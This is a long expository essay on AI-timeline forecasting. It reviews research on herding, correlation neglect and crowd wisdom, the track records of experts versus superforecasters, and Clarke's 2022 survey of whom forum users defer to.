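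In later experiments, people followed others less than they should have. Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 of these experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010). When following others against their own evidence would have been the better choice, participants did so less than half the time. On average, they went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Someone trying to be right as often as possible would do so whenever the odds were better than even.

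Like the mild overconfidence in the cascade models, this stubbornness helps those who come later. In the earlier example, the group's accuracy reached 69% when everyone followed their own evidence at a tie. It rises to 77% if people need odds of 2 to 1 before they go against their own evidence, because a cascade then starts only when one answer leads by three.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI timelines. Everyone in these experiments had some evidence of their own and knew that nobody else's was better. A newcomer to timelines may have hardly any evidence and may think that Ana has a lot, so he has much less reason to keep his own view when she disagrees.

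### Counting the same evidence twice

People may follow others too little when they have their own evidence, yet give too much weight to several reports that come from one source. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested the second tendency in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number, and four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate of it. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged that estimate with a different computer's estimate. The researchers explained how the reports worked, so these participants could recover the original four estimates and average them.

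Suppose the original estimates are 100, 60, 40 and 20. Their average is 55. A participant in the second group sees 100, 80, 70 and 60. If he averages those, he gets 77.5, which gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight when it should have 25%. Many participants made this kind of mistake, although most of them could do the arithmetic needed to avoid it. They did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the original estimates.

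Three colleagues who have each moved halfway to Ana's date are like the three reports. Ben's task is harder than the participants' because nobody tells him how far each colleague has moved. Making people think about the original sources helped in the laboratory, and Ben can do the same by asking his colleagues for their independent impressions.

People may also trust advisors more when the advisors agree with each other. In an ongoing study that Soll describes, participants imagined owning a retail company and had four consultants to predict its value. Participants who saw only the consultants' areas of expertise preferred a varied group. A varied group will naturally disagree more, but participants who saw only the predictions were more willing to rely on consultants who gave similar answers.

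### Seeing other people's guesses

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known experiment on this subject. In it, 144 students in Zurich were divided into groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Between estimates they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing. They worked in separate cubicles and earned money for estimates close to the truth, so they had little reason to conform.

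When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer tended to end up towards the edge of the group's range instead of near the middle, and sometimes outside it. These students also became more confident than those who had not seen others' answers.

The groups' error fell slightly, though this result is often described as showing that people who see others' guesses do worse. For example, *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* (Yong, 2011) quotes a summary by Jonah Lehrer in which each round led to worse guesses. Lorenz and colleagues think the error fell partly by accident. A few enormous guesses had pulled the averages above the truth, while most students had guessed too low, so seeing the average led them to revise in the right direction. Their measure of group error gives less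 weight to enormous guesses.

The individual students improved as well. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, cites a reanalysis by Farrell, who found that individual errors had decreased. This follows from an identity that Lorenz and colleagues themselves used:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

where diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. Suppose the right date is 2036 and two people say 2030 and 2050. Their squared errors are 36 and 196, which average 116. The mean of their dates is 2040, with a squared error of 16, and the diversity is 100. If both then move to 2040, the average individual error drops from 116 to 16 and the group's error stays at 16. Both people would be right to be more confident in their own dates than before. An outsider, however, can no longer tell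 from their dates that 2036 is a serious possibility.

For AI timelines, the narrowing of the range of forecasts may matter more than the error of the average. Someone planning for the future needs to know which dates are plausible, and will get a misleadingly narrow range from forecasters who have already compared forecasts. The experiment may understate the problem because its participants were anonymous. Becker describes a 1955 study in which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found that people conformed considerably more when they could see one another.

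### When copying the best guess works

A simpler experiment suggests that seeing another person's guess can harm or help, depending on whose guess it is. In *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?*, King, Cheng and colleagues (2012) asked 429 people at a college open day to guess the number of sweets in a jar. The jar held 752. Yong reports that 82 people who guessed without any other information had a median guess of 751.

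Other visitors first heard either the previous person's guess, a random earlier guess or the average of all earlier guesses. The medians in these groups ranged from 882 to 1,109, or 17% to 47% too high. Another group heard the most accurate guess so far, and its median was 795, about 6% too high. This group made fewer very large guesses, and groups of about 10 were roughly as accurate as groups of 70.

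This result is weaker evidence for deferring to an expert than it looks because, as Yong points out, King already knew how many sweets there were and used that knowledge to choose which guess to show. The visitors were copying a hint from the experimenter. Giving forecasters of transformative AI a similar hint would require someone who already knew the date. Even with the hint, the visitors' median guess was less accurate than that of people who had guessed alone, though their individual guesses varied less.

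In the press release for *Is the true 'wisdom of the crowd' to copy successful individuals?* (2011), King said that a group should either combine completely independent opinions or copy successful individuals, and that anything in between seemed doomed to failure. That goes too far, because select crowds and some groups whose members exchange estimates fall in between and can succeed.

People can also influence an expert's answer by the way they ask the question. Soll, Larrick and Jessica Reif asked people to estimate the height of the Chicago Tribune building and then choose how to ask for a second opinion. About 40% chose a question that included their own estimate. Three quarters of those who mainly wanted to look competent did this, compared with a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the answer. If Ben wants Ana's independent impression, he should ask her for a date without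 mentioning 2045.

### Groups with and without a central person

Lorenz and colleagues let everyone in a group see the same information. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the pattern of contacts matters by randomly assigning people to one of three conditions. In the decentralized networks, everyone saw the same number of other people's estimates. In the centralized networks, one person was connected to far more people than anyone else. People in the control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The tasks were numerical, such as guessing the number of gumballs in a jar.

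In decentralized networks, the groups' estimates became more accurate. Becker attributes this to differences in how much people revise their estimates. If people who are closer to the truth are also more confident, they will revise less, and the others will move towards them. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 110 and 170, for an average of 140. If the first moves a fifth of the way towards the second, to 122, and the second moves halfway towards the first, to 140, their new average is 131. The average improves because the more accurate person moved less, even though neither was told who was right.

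The central person's estimate dominated the centralized networks, and those groups were as likely to get worse as to get better. The outcome depended largely on one person, though Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarizes it as a loss of accuracy. The researchers assigned people to positions at random, as the appendix to *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* explains, so the experiment shows the danger of giving an ordinary person a central position. If people working on a real question choose someone knowledgeable for the centre, they may do better.

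The decentralized groups benefited because their more confident members tended to be more accurate. That link is plausible for guesses about gumballs but much less certain for forecasts of AI timelines. Someone may be confident about 2035 because she has good evidence, or because she has defended the date in public for ten years.

### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict, but they gave influence to different people.

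| Study and condition | Who gained influence | Did the right answer affect what people saw? | Group's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Nobody in particular | No | About as accurate, with less spread |
| King and colleagues, ordinary guesses | Whoever had guessed earlier | No | 17% to 47% too high |
| King and colleagues, best guess | Whoever was closest so far | Yes | About 6% too high |
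| Becker and colleagues, decentralized | Probably the more accurate people | No | More accurate |
| Becker and colleagues, centralized | A person placed there at random | No | As likely to get worse as better |

A central person's effect depends on their accuracy compared with the whole group, which is a much higher standard than being more accurate than its typical member. Suppose Ana has a spread of 6 years and 39 colleagues each have a spread of 12, with unrelated errors and no lean towards early or late dates. The plain average of all 40 has a mean squared error of 3.5. If Ana gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the error rises to 9.9, although she is twice as accurate as anyone else. Her spread would have to be below about 3.2 years for this weighting to beat the plain average.

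If the 39 colleagues' forecasts are all biased 8 years too early and Ana's isn't, the plain average has an error of 64, and giving Ana half the weight reduces it to 26. So a central expert helps most when everyone else shares a mistake that she avoids. On a question with regular feedback, people could discover such a mistake and who avoids it. Without feedback, Ben can't tell whether Ana is correcting a shared bias or introducing one of her own.

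Centola calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds (*Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, 2022). When the 2017 experiment came out, he concluded that it is better for people to argue with one another than to let opinion leaders rule (*New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail*, 2017).

Others think the effect of concentrated influence depends on the question. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker, with 2,885 participants. They found that concentrated influence tended to help when a few first guesses were enormous, and to hurt when the guesses were closer to a bell curve.

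Suppose the right answer is 200 and six people guess 100, 150, 150, 200, 250 and 5,000. Their average is 975. Now suppose one of them, chosen at random, becomes the leader, whose guess gets a third of the weight while the plain average gets the rest. If the leader is one of the first five, the result is between 683 and 733, which is closer to the truth. If the leader is the person who guessed 5,000, the result is 2,317. A random leader therefore helps five times out of six, but the average size of the error is still 775, the same as without a leader. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how often a centralized group comes closer to the truth rather than its average squared error.

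In this example the median, 175, is much better than either method. Forecasts of AI's arrival can be similarly lopsided, since a few people may name dates centuries away. Taking the median corrects for this without giving anyone extra influence. The reanalysis also didn't observe influence directly in every case. It treated a group's average before discussion as fully decentralized and assumed that discussion could only concentrate influence. A follow-up, *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), found the role of centralization statistically uncertain in the earlier data and concluded that a proper test would need an impractically large sample.

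### Asking the same language model

If many people ask the same language model for forecasts, it could become the center of a very large network. Asking several models would help only if they make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. They were about the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

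By the formula for m, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of that correlation comes from the questions being hard to predict, so it doesn't necessarily mean the models share the same faults. Spiro measured each error as the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so two forecasters who say 50% to every question will have identical errors, even if 50% is the best anyone could do. All three models did share a tendency to give probabilities that were too high on average.

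Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the answers the models later gave. But both had moved towards what happened, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any model's, so they had little reason to copy the models.

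Spiro didn't observe whether any forecaster had consulted a model. A direct test could repeat the Zurich experiment with a chatbot's answer in place of the group's average, and compare people who all consult one model with people who consult different ones. For timelines, it would also help to know where the chatbot got its date. If the date came from the same few reports that Ana and her colleagues have read, Ben would be hearing their forecasts again from what looks like a new source.

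## Forecasting records: do those who think longest predict best?

The students in these experiments mostly guessed at things they had never studied. Since at least 1930, researchers have been checking whether people who have followed a subject for decades predict better. That year, Garfield Cox compared experts and novices at forecasting share prices and found no advantage for the experts.

### Expertise beyond a modest level

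In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), J. Scott Armstrong reviewed Cox's study and many others from finance, psychology, medicine, sport and other fields. He concluded that a small amount of expertise helps people forecast change, that anyone can acquire this amount quickly, and that more of it adds little. He advised hiring the cheapest expert.

In a typical study, Austin Grigg had undergraduates, trainees and psychologists with doctorates listen to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predict how each client would fill in some personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists, and both did better than the undergraduates. Reputation was no better a guide than training. Alfred Cowles reviewed 255 editorials by Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor known for successful forecasts. Hamilton predicted 90 changes in the market between 1902 and 1929 and was right about 45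 of them.

Armstrong found three studies in which experts did better, all by small margins. The closest to AI timelines is George Wise's check of 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940, many of them about technology. People with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. Armstrong thought an advantage that shows up only in large samples has no practical use in judging one expert.

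Share prices are an unusually hard test because they already reflect much of what well-informed investors know. Armstrong also admitted that the studies didn't cover every area, and he limited his conclusion to forecasts of change, since experts seemed useful for assessing the current situation. That limit matters for timelines because a forecast has to start from what AI systems can do today, which Ana probably knows much better than Ben.

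Expertise may even do some harm. Armstrong suggested that the more expert people feel, the less they use evidence that contradicts their views. In one experiment, practising clinicians examined invented data about patients. They saw the links they expected, though the data didn't contain them, and had great difficulty seeing very strong links that were there.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much larger test on people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Tetlock then waited to see what happened, so the project took almost 20 years.

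The economist John Kay puts the total in Tetlock's study at 30,000 predictions from 300 experts. The experts did a little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Tetlock also tested undergraduates, who worked from a one-page summary of each issue, and "dilettantes", who knew about as much as a diligent newspaper reader. The dilettantes did much better than the undergraduates and almost as well as the experts. Like Armstrong's studies, this suggests that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts a lot but further knowledge adds little.

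Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts with more years of experience were no more accurate than those with fewer, and that experts forecasting in their own field were no more accurate than those forecasting outside it. Knowing a subject well raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

Better-known experts tended to make worse forecasts, though Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the correlation as mild. Style of reasoning distinguished good forecasters most clearly. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who applies one big idea to everything, and "fox", for someone who draws on many smaller ones. Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs scored slightly below random guessing. Kay reports that Tetlock used this distinction to explain the result about fame. Journalists looking for a clear story would probably call a hedgehog.

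If the same holds for AI, asking the best-known expert for a timeline may work less well than asking an obscure but well-read colleague. But Tetlock's experts had little chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) recalled how political advisers on the left and right explained away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union, with no feedback to correct them. People whose forecasts are scored regularly might improve with practice.

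### Years on a subject and effort on a forecast

Saying that Ana has thought most about timelines could mean that she has spent fifteen years on the subject or that she worked unusually hard on her current forecast. Tetlock's study measured something like time spent on a subject, while the Good Judgment Project, which he helped run, measured effort on current forecasts.

The project competed in a forecasting tournament organised by a US intelligence research agency. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues analysed two years of the tournament, in which 743 people made forecasts on 199 questions. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by 1 April 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, and they received constant feedback on their accuracy.

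The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. If someone gives 75% to an event and it occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53 on these questions, and the participants averaged 0.30.

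Some forecasters were consistently better than others. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. These forecasters had attempted about 15 questions each on average. Over the remaining questions, the two groups still differed in accuracy by more than half a standard deviation.

The researchers also checked which characteristics went with accuracy. The table gives the correlations, with the sign changed so that a positive number means better forecasts. Suppose Ben picks two of these forecasters at random and knows only which one scores higher on a measure. The last column shows how often that person will be the more accurate of the two. For bell-shaped scores and a correlation of r, this probability is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

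| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Chance the higher scorer is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 | 66% |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 60% |
| Test of pattern reasoning | 0.23 | 57% |
| Test of political knowledge (second year) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Main measures combined, with training and teamwork | 0.64 | 72% |

Mellers and colleagues found that time spent on a forecast correlated with accuracy more strongly than political knowledge did. They measured time spent on one question before answering it, not years of study. Some of the correlation reflects working conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and team members both spent longer on questions and made better forecasts. When the researchers controlled for the other measures, time predicted accuracy much less strongly than the number of revisions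 did.

None of these measures would let Ben pick a single best forecaster with much confidence. In the earlier example, where one forecaster's errors were typically half as large as the other's, picking one beat averaging the two only if he could spot the better forecaster at least 75% of the time. Using all the measures together, he would do so 72% of the time, and Mellers and colleagues warned that their correlations would be smaller in new data. The measures would be more useful for choosing a select crowd. The participants were all graduates who did well on the knowledge tests, so the table understates how much a complete novice would gain by learning something.

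Frequent revision helped largely because the score was an average over all the days a question was open. Someone who keeps up with the news will have a better forecast in the final month than someone who answered once and left. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the advantage of frequent revisers disappeared. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) used over 400,000 predictions from four years of tournaments and found that the better forecasters revised in small steps. If Ben copies Ana's date once and never checks back, he gets none of the benefit of revising.

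The new data gave less support to Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs. Participants rated how much like a fox or a hedgehog they were, and their ratings didn't significantly predict their accuracy, perhaps because people are poor judges of their own thinking style. Willingness to consider evidence against one's views did predict accuracy, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.10).

The tournament made superforecasters famous. The literature review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls the common claim that they beat intelligence analysts by 30% a misconception. It traces the figure to a comparison that used the project's best method of combining forecasts, rather than the forecasts of individual superforecasters. The review found surprisingly few comparisons of experts with skilled generalists. In the best of them, health professionals and forecasters did about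 equally well.

### More information, more confidence

People who spend longer on a question collect more information, which can make them more confident without making them more accurate. Stuart Oskamp reported this in 1965 for psychologists and students who read a case history in stages. In a later experiment, eight horse-racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 races, first with the five facts they considered most useful and then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy was the same with 40 facts as with five, but their confidence rose with each increase.

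Tsai, Klayman and Hastie found a similar gap in three studies, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (2008). In one, experts on college football predicted the outcomes of games, and their confidence increased more than their accuracy as they received more information (described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues concluded that people don't allow for their limited ability to use additional facts.

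Some information can make forecasts worse. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the names of the teams they were betting on earned less than those who didn't, but believed the names had helped. But in an experiment published in 1986, more information made people less overconfident. They estimated a set of quantities and gave a range for each, and with more information their estimates improved and their ranges became wider.

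An overconfident expert can make Ben far too sure of his date while making the date itself only slightly less accurate. Suppose, as before, that Ben's errors have a spread of 12 years and Ana's a spread of 6, and that their errors are unrelated. After another year of reading, Ana is no more accurate but thinks her spread is 3. If Ben believes her, he will put a weight of 0.94 on her date instead of 0.8, which raises his mean squared error only from 28.8 to 32.4. But he will think his own spread is now 2.9 years when it is really 5.7, so the range of dates he plans for will be about half as wide as it should be.

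### Early predictions about AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made by experts and non-experts since the 1950s. The two groups' predictions looked much alike, and many in both groups expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing. The predictions that had already failed also resembled those still open.

This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but not that they were equally accurate. Finding out whether specialists know more required asking both groups the same questions about AI and waiting to see which predictions came true.

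### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Four of the AI outcomes allow a direct comparison. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probability each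 group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four, although both groups underestimated progress. Suppose Ben started with even odds on which group to trust about AI. If the four results were independent, he could multiply the ratios to get odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would probably have been wrong on every one. If he counts them as a single result of average strength, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

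Across all 38 questions, the groups in the tournament were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gain from choosing the most accurate group over the least accurate.

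A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group, which again fits the idea that some knowledge helps a lot. But individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat two simple rules, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so these rules were likely to do well.

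Both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies, and the experts did so by more, which suggests another reason to be careful about their success on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

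In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or people may tend to work on a technology because they expect a lot from it, and the AI experts may have happened to choose one that did well. Four related outcomes are too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

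### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The Institute now surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among experts. Someone who copies one expert's whole distribution therefore misses the half that comes from disagreement.

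Experts on the panel have repeatedly underestimated AI performance on benchmarks. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

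A reader pointed out that the test behind this apparent four-year error had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the best single score but nearly right about what AI systems could do.

In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast a measure called the 80% time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. If the model succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, its 80% time horizon is three hours, however long the model itself takes.

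The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts were:

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year an 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

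On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. The experts' median will also be too low if the best result at year-end exceeds Mythos's by more than 18 minutes. The superforecasters' median was only six minutes higher than the experts'.

The experts' answers in the two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. For the horizon to go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, it must double about every seven months. At that rate it would pass 8 hours around September 2027, but the median expert says 2030. Either many experts expect progress to slow, or they answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters' answers are more consistent.

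In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, and in late 2025 the panel's experts still did on questions where the groups disagreed. By spring 2026, however, the superforecasters expected AI to complete 8-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. If AI can do so by 2028, this question will count in favour of the superforecasters, who are generalists. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 also rose more, by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale compared with 0.20 for the experts.

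The panel's experts and superforecasters give similar longer-range forecasts, as they do for the near term. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defines this as an affordable AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job. If panelists do agree, the median expert expects them to do so in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

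People who repeat "2050" will probably leave out the condition that the event happens at all. An expert who gave exactly the median answers, including a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens at all, would consider the event more likely than not by around 2057. The experts were also predicting what panelists will agree on, not directly what will be true. The discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute had to correct how it presented an earlier question of this kind.

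### Benchmarks and arrival dates

Larsen thought superforecasters had a bad record on AI. The 2022 tournament supports him on benchmarks, where the specialists on average assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did. Ben could reasonably prefer a specialist for forecasting next year's test scores, although the 2026 panel gives him little reason to expect a large difference.

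But he wants to know when transformative AI will arrive, and test scores are only part of that. A timeline combines a forecast of when AI will pass some test with a forecast of how long after that it will take to change the world. Suppose the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, with a spread of 2 years for the first and 10 for the second. The spread for the whole timeline is then √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2 years. Predicting test scores perfectly would reduce it only to 10.

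People disagree most about the second part. Dora could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still expect transformative AI in 2060, because she thinks companies will take decades to reorganise around it. Ana could be right that it will arrive in 2035 even if her benchmark forecasts were all off by two years. METR (2025) noted that researchers were getting better at measuring how well AI does AI research, but still disagreed significantly about what the measurements imply. Its pilot survey had 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, too few to settle which group judges those implications better.

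Ben can still learn something from benchmarks. If Dora's date depends on the claim that language models will never solve hard mathematics problems, the Olympiad result is evidence against it. A benchmark is relevant to someone's timeline to the extent that the opposite result would have changed it. So Ben learns more by asking Ana and Dora in advance which results would change their dates than by adding up their scores afterwards.

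The Institute also checked whether accurate short-term forecasters in the tournament shared a view of the distant future. They didn't, as the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. If good short-term forecasters had clustered around high or low estimates, Ben might have followed them, though he would still have had to assume that their skill carried over to long-term questions.

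### What nobody has been able to score

The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and the longest for 418 days. Even within that range, forecasting gets harder the further ahead the event is. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Tetlock's earlier study covered forecasts up to five years ahead, and the tournament's answered questions went up to about three years. The median expert's date for artificial general intelligence is 24 years away.

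No record shows whether the people who forecast best over three years also forecast best over 24 years. There is also no record of how much a forecaster gains from fifteen years of thinking about AI timelines, because nobody has followed such people and a comparison group for long enough on enough questions.

The strength of the evidence will also depend on the outcome. The tournament's next questions close in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the odds that the experts are the better guides should rise ninefold, but if he doesn't, they should fall only by a factor of about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Several more years without transformative AI would also be weak evidence against people who predict early dates,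 and wouldn't show whether 2045 or 2060 is the better estimate.

AI forecasters might eventually supply longer records. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says such systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. Unlike a person, an AI forecaster can be restarted from a snapshot of old data and answer the same questions repeatedly. A system with no information from after 2010 could make thousands of forecasts about 2025 in an afternoon, and researchers could test whether skill over one year predicts skill over fifteen. They would first have to ensure that no later information had leaked into the system.

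## Who defers to whom on AI timelines: a survey and public statements

No forecaster has a long enough record to show skill at predicting AI decades ahead, so people who want a timeline have to choose whom to trust on other grounds. Clarke suspected in 2022 that most of them trusted the same few people. Many could give a date when asked, but few seemed to have formed an independent impression, and they seldom explained where the date came from. They might be treating each other's dates as separate judgements when all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

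Clarke listed four harms this could cause. People could become too sure of their timelines. A community could think it had more or less settled the question because its members kept hearing the same dates. People who talk mostly to one another could converge on similar dates for no good reason. And people who never discuss how they defer might do it badly without noticing. Clarke added that convergence within small groups isn't always bad, since it's useful for different groups to do serious work on different assumptions.

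Clarke used "overconfidence" to mean that new evidence would move people too little. Suppose Ben starts with even odds on transformative AI by 2040, and ten colleagues tell him they expect it. If he treats each opinion as independent evidence that doubles the odds, he reaches 1,024 to 1. But if all ten got the view from Ana, he should double the odds only once, to 2 to 1. He then learns something that should cut his odds to a quarter. His probability should fall to 33%, but it stays above 99%.

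Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's post, wrote that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain level of capability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. He found a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, though by 2022 Gaensbauer had forgotten what the capability was.

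Everyone in that chain had a correct forecast, and Hassabis was probably a good person to follow on what AI would do within a year, since he ran a leading laboratory. But a dozen people had given Gaensbauer only about as much evidence as one person would have, and almost none of them could explain the reasoning behind the forecast.

### The survey of October 2022

At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke ran a survey to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two forums where people often discuss the topic, named whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. They could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

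Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that respondents named themselves and Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Next came Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Respondents named each of these four about twice as often, or more, as anyone further down the list. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the same people stayed at the top.

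These ratios fit Clarke's suspicion fairly well. Suppose they were exactly two to one, so that for every four mentions of Cotra there were two of each of the next four people and one of each of, say, twelve others. If these 17 people were independent and equally accurate, an average of their dates weighted by mentions would be as good as a plain average of about 13 forecasters. (That is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.)

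The sources weren't all independent. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's 2020 report into one cluster, and Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, into another. Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself. Clarke used clusters because some people's views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. mccaffary, who wrote the code for the analysis, says in *AI timelines deference* that the evidence for this was that people had written a report together or repeatedly expressed similar views in public.

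In the example, treating Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as a single forecaster reduces the 13 to about 7. That probably goes too far, because people who express similar views in public may have reached them separately, although a respondent who names both Cotra and her report has clearly named one source twice. The right number is therefore likely between 7 and 13, so "ten people" is a reasonable guess for these respondents. Clarke was nonetheless surprised by how many different people they named.

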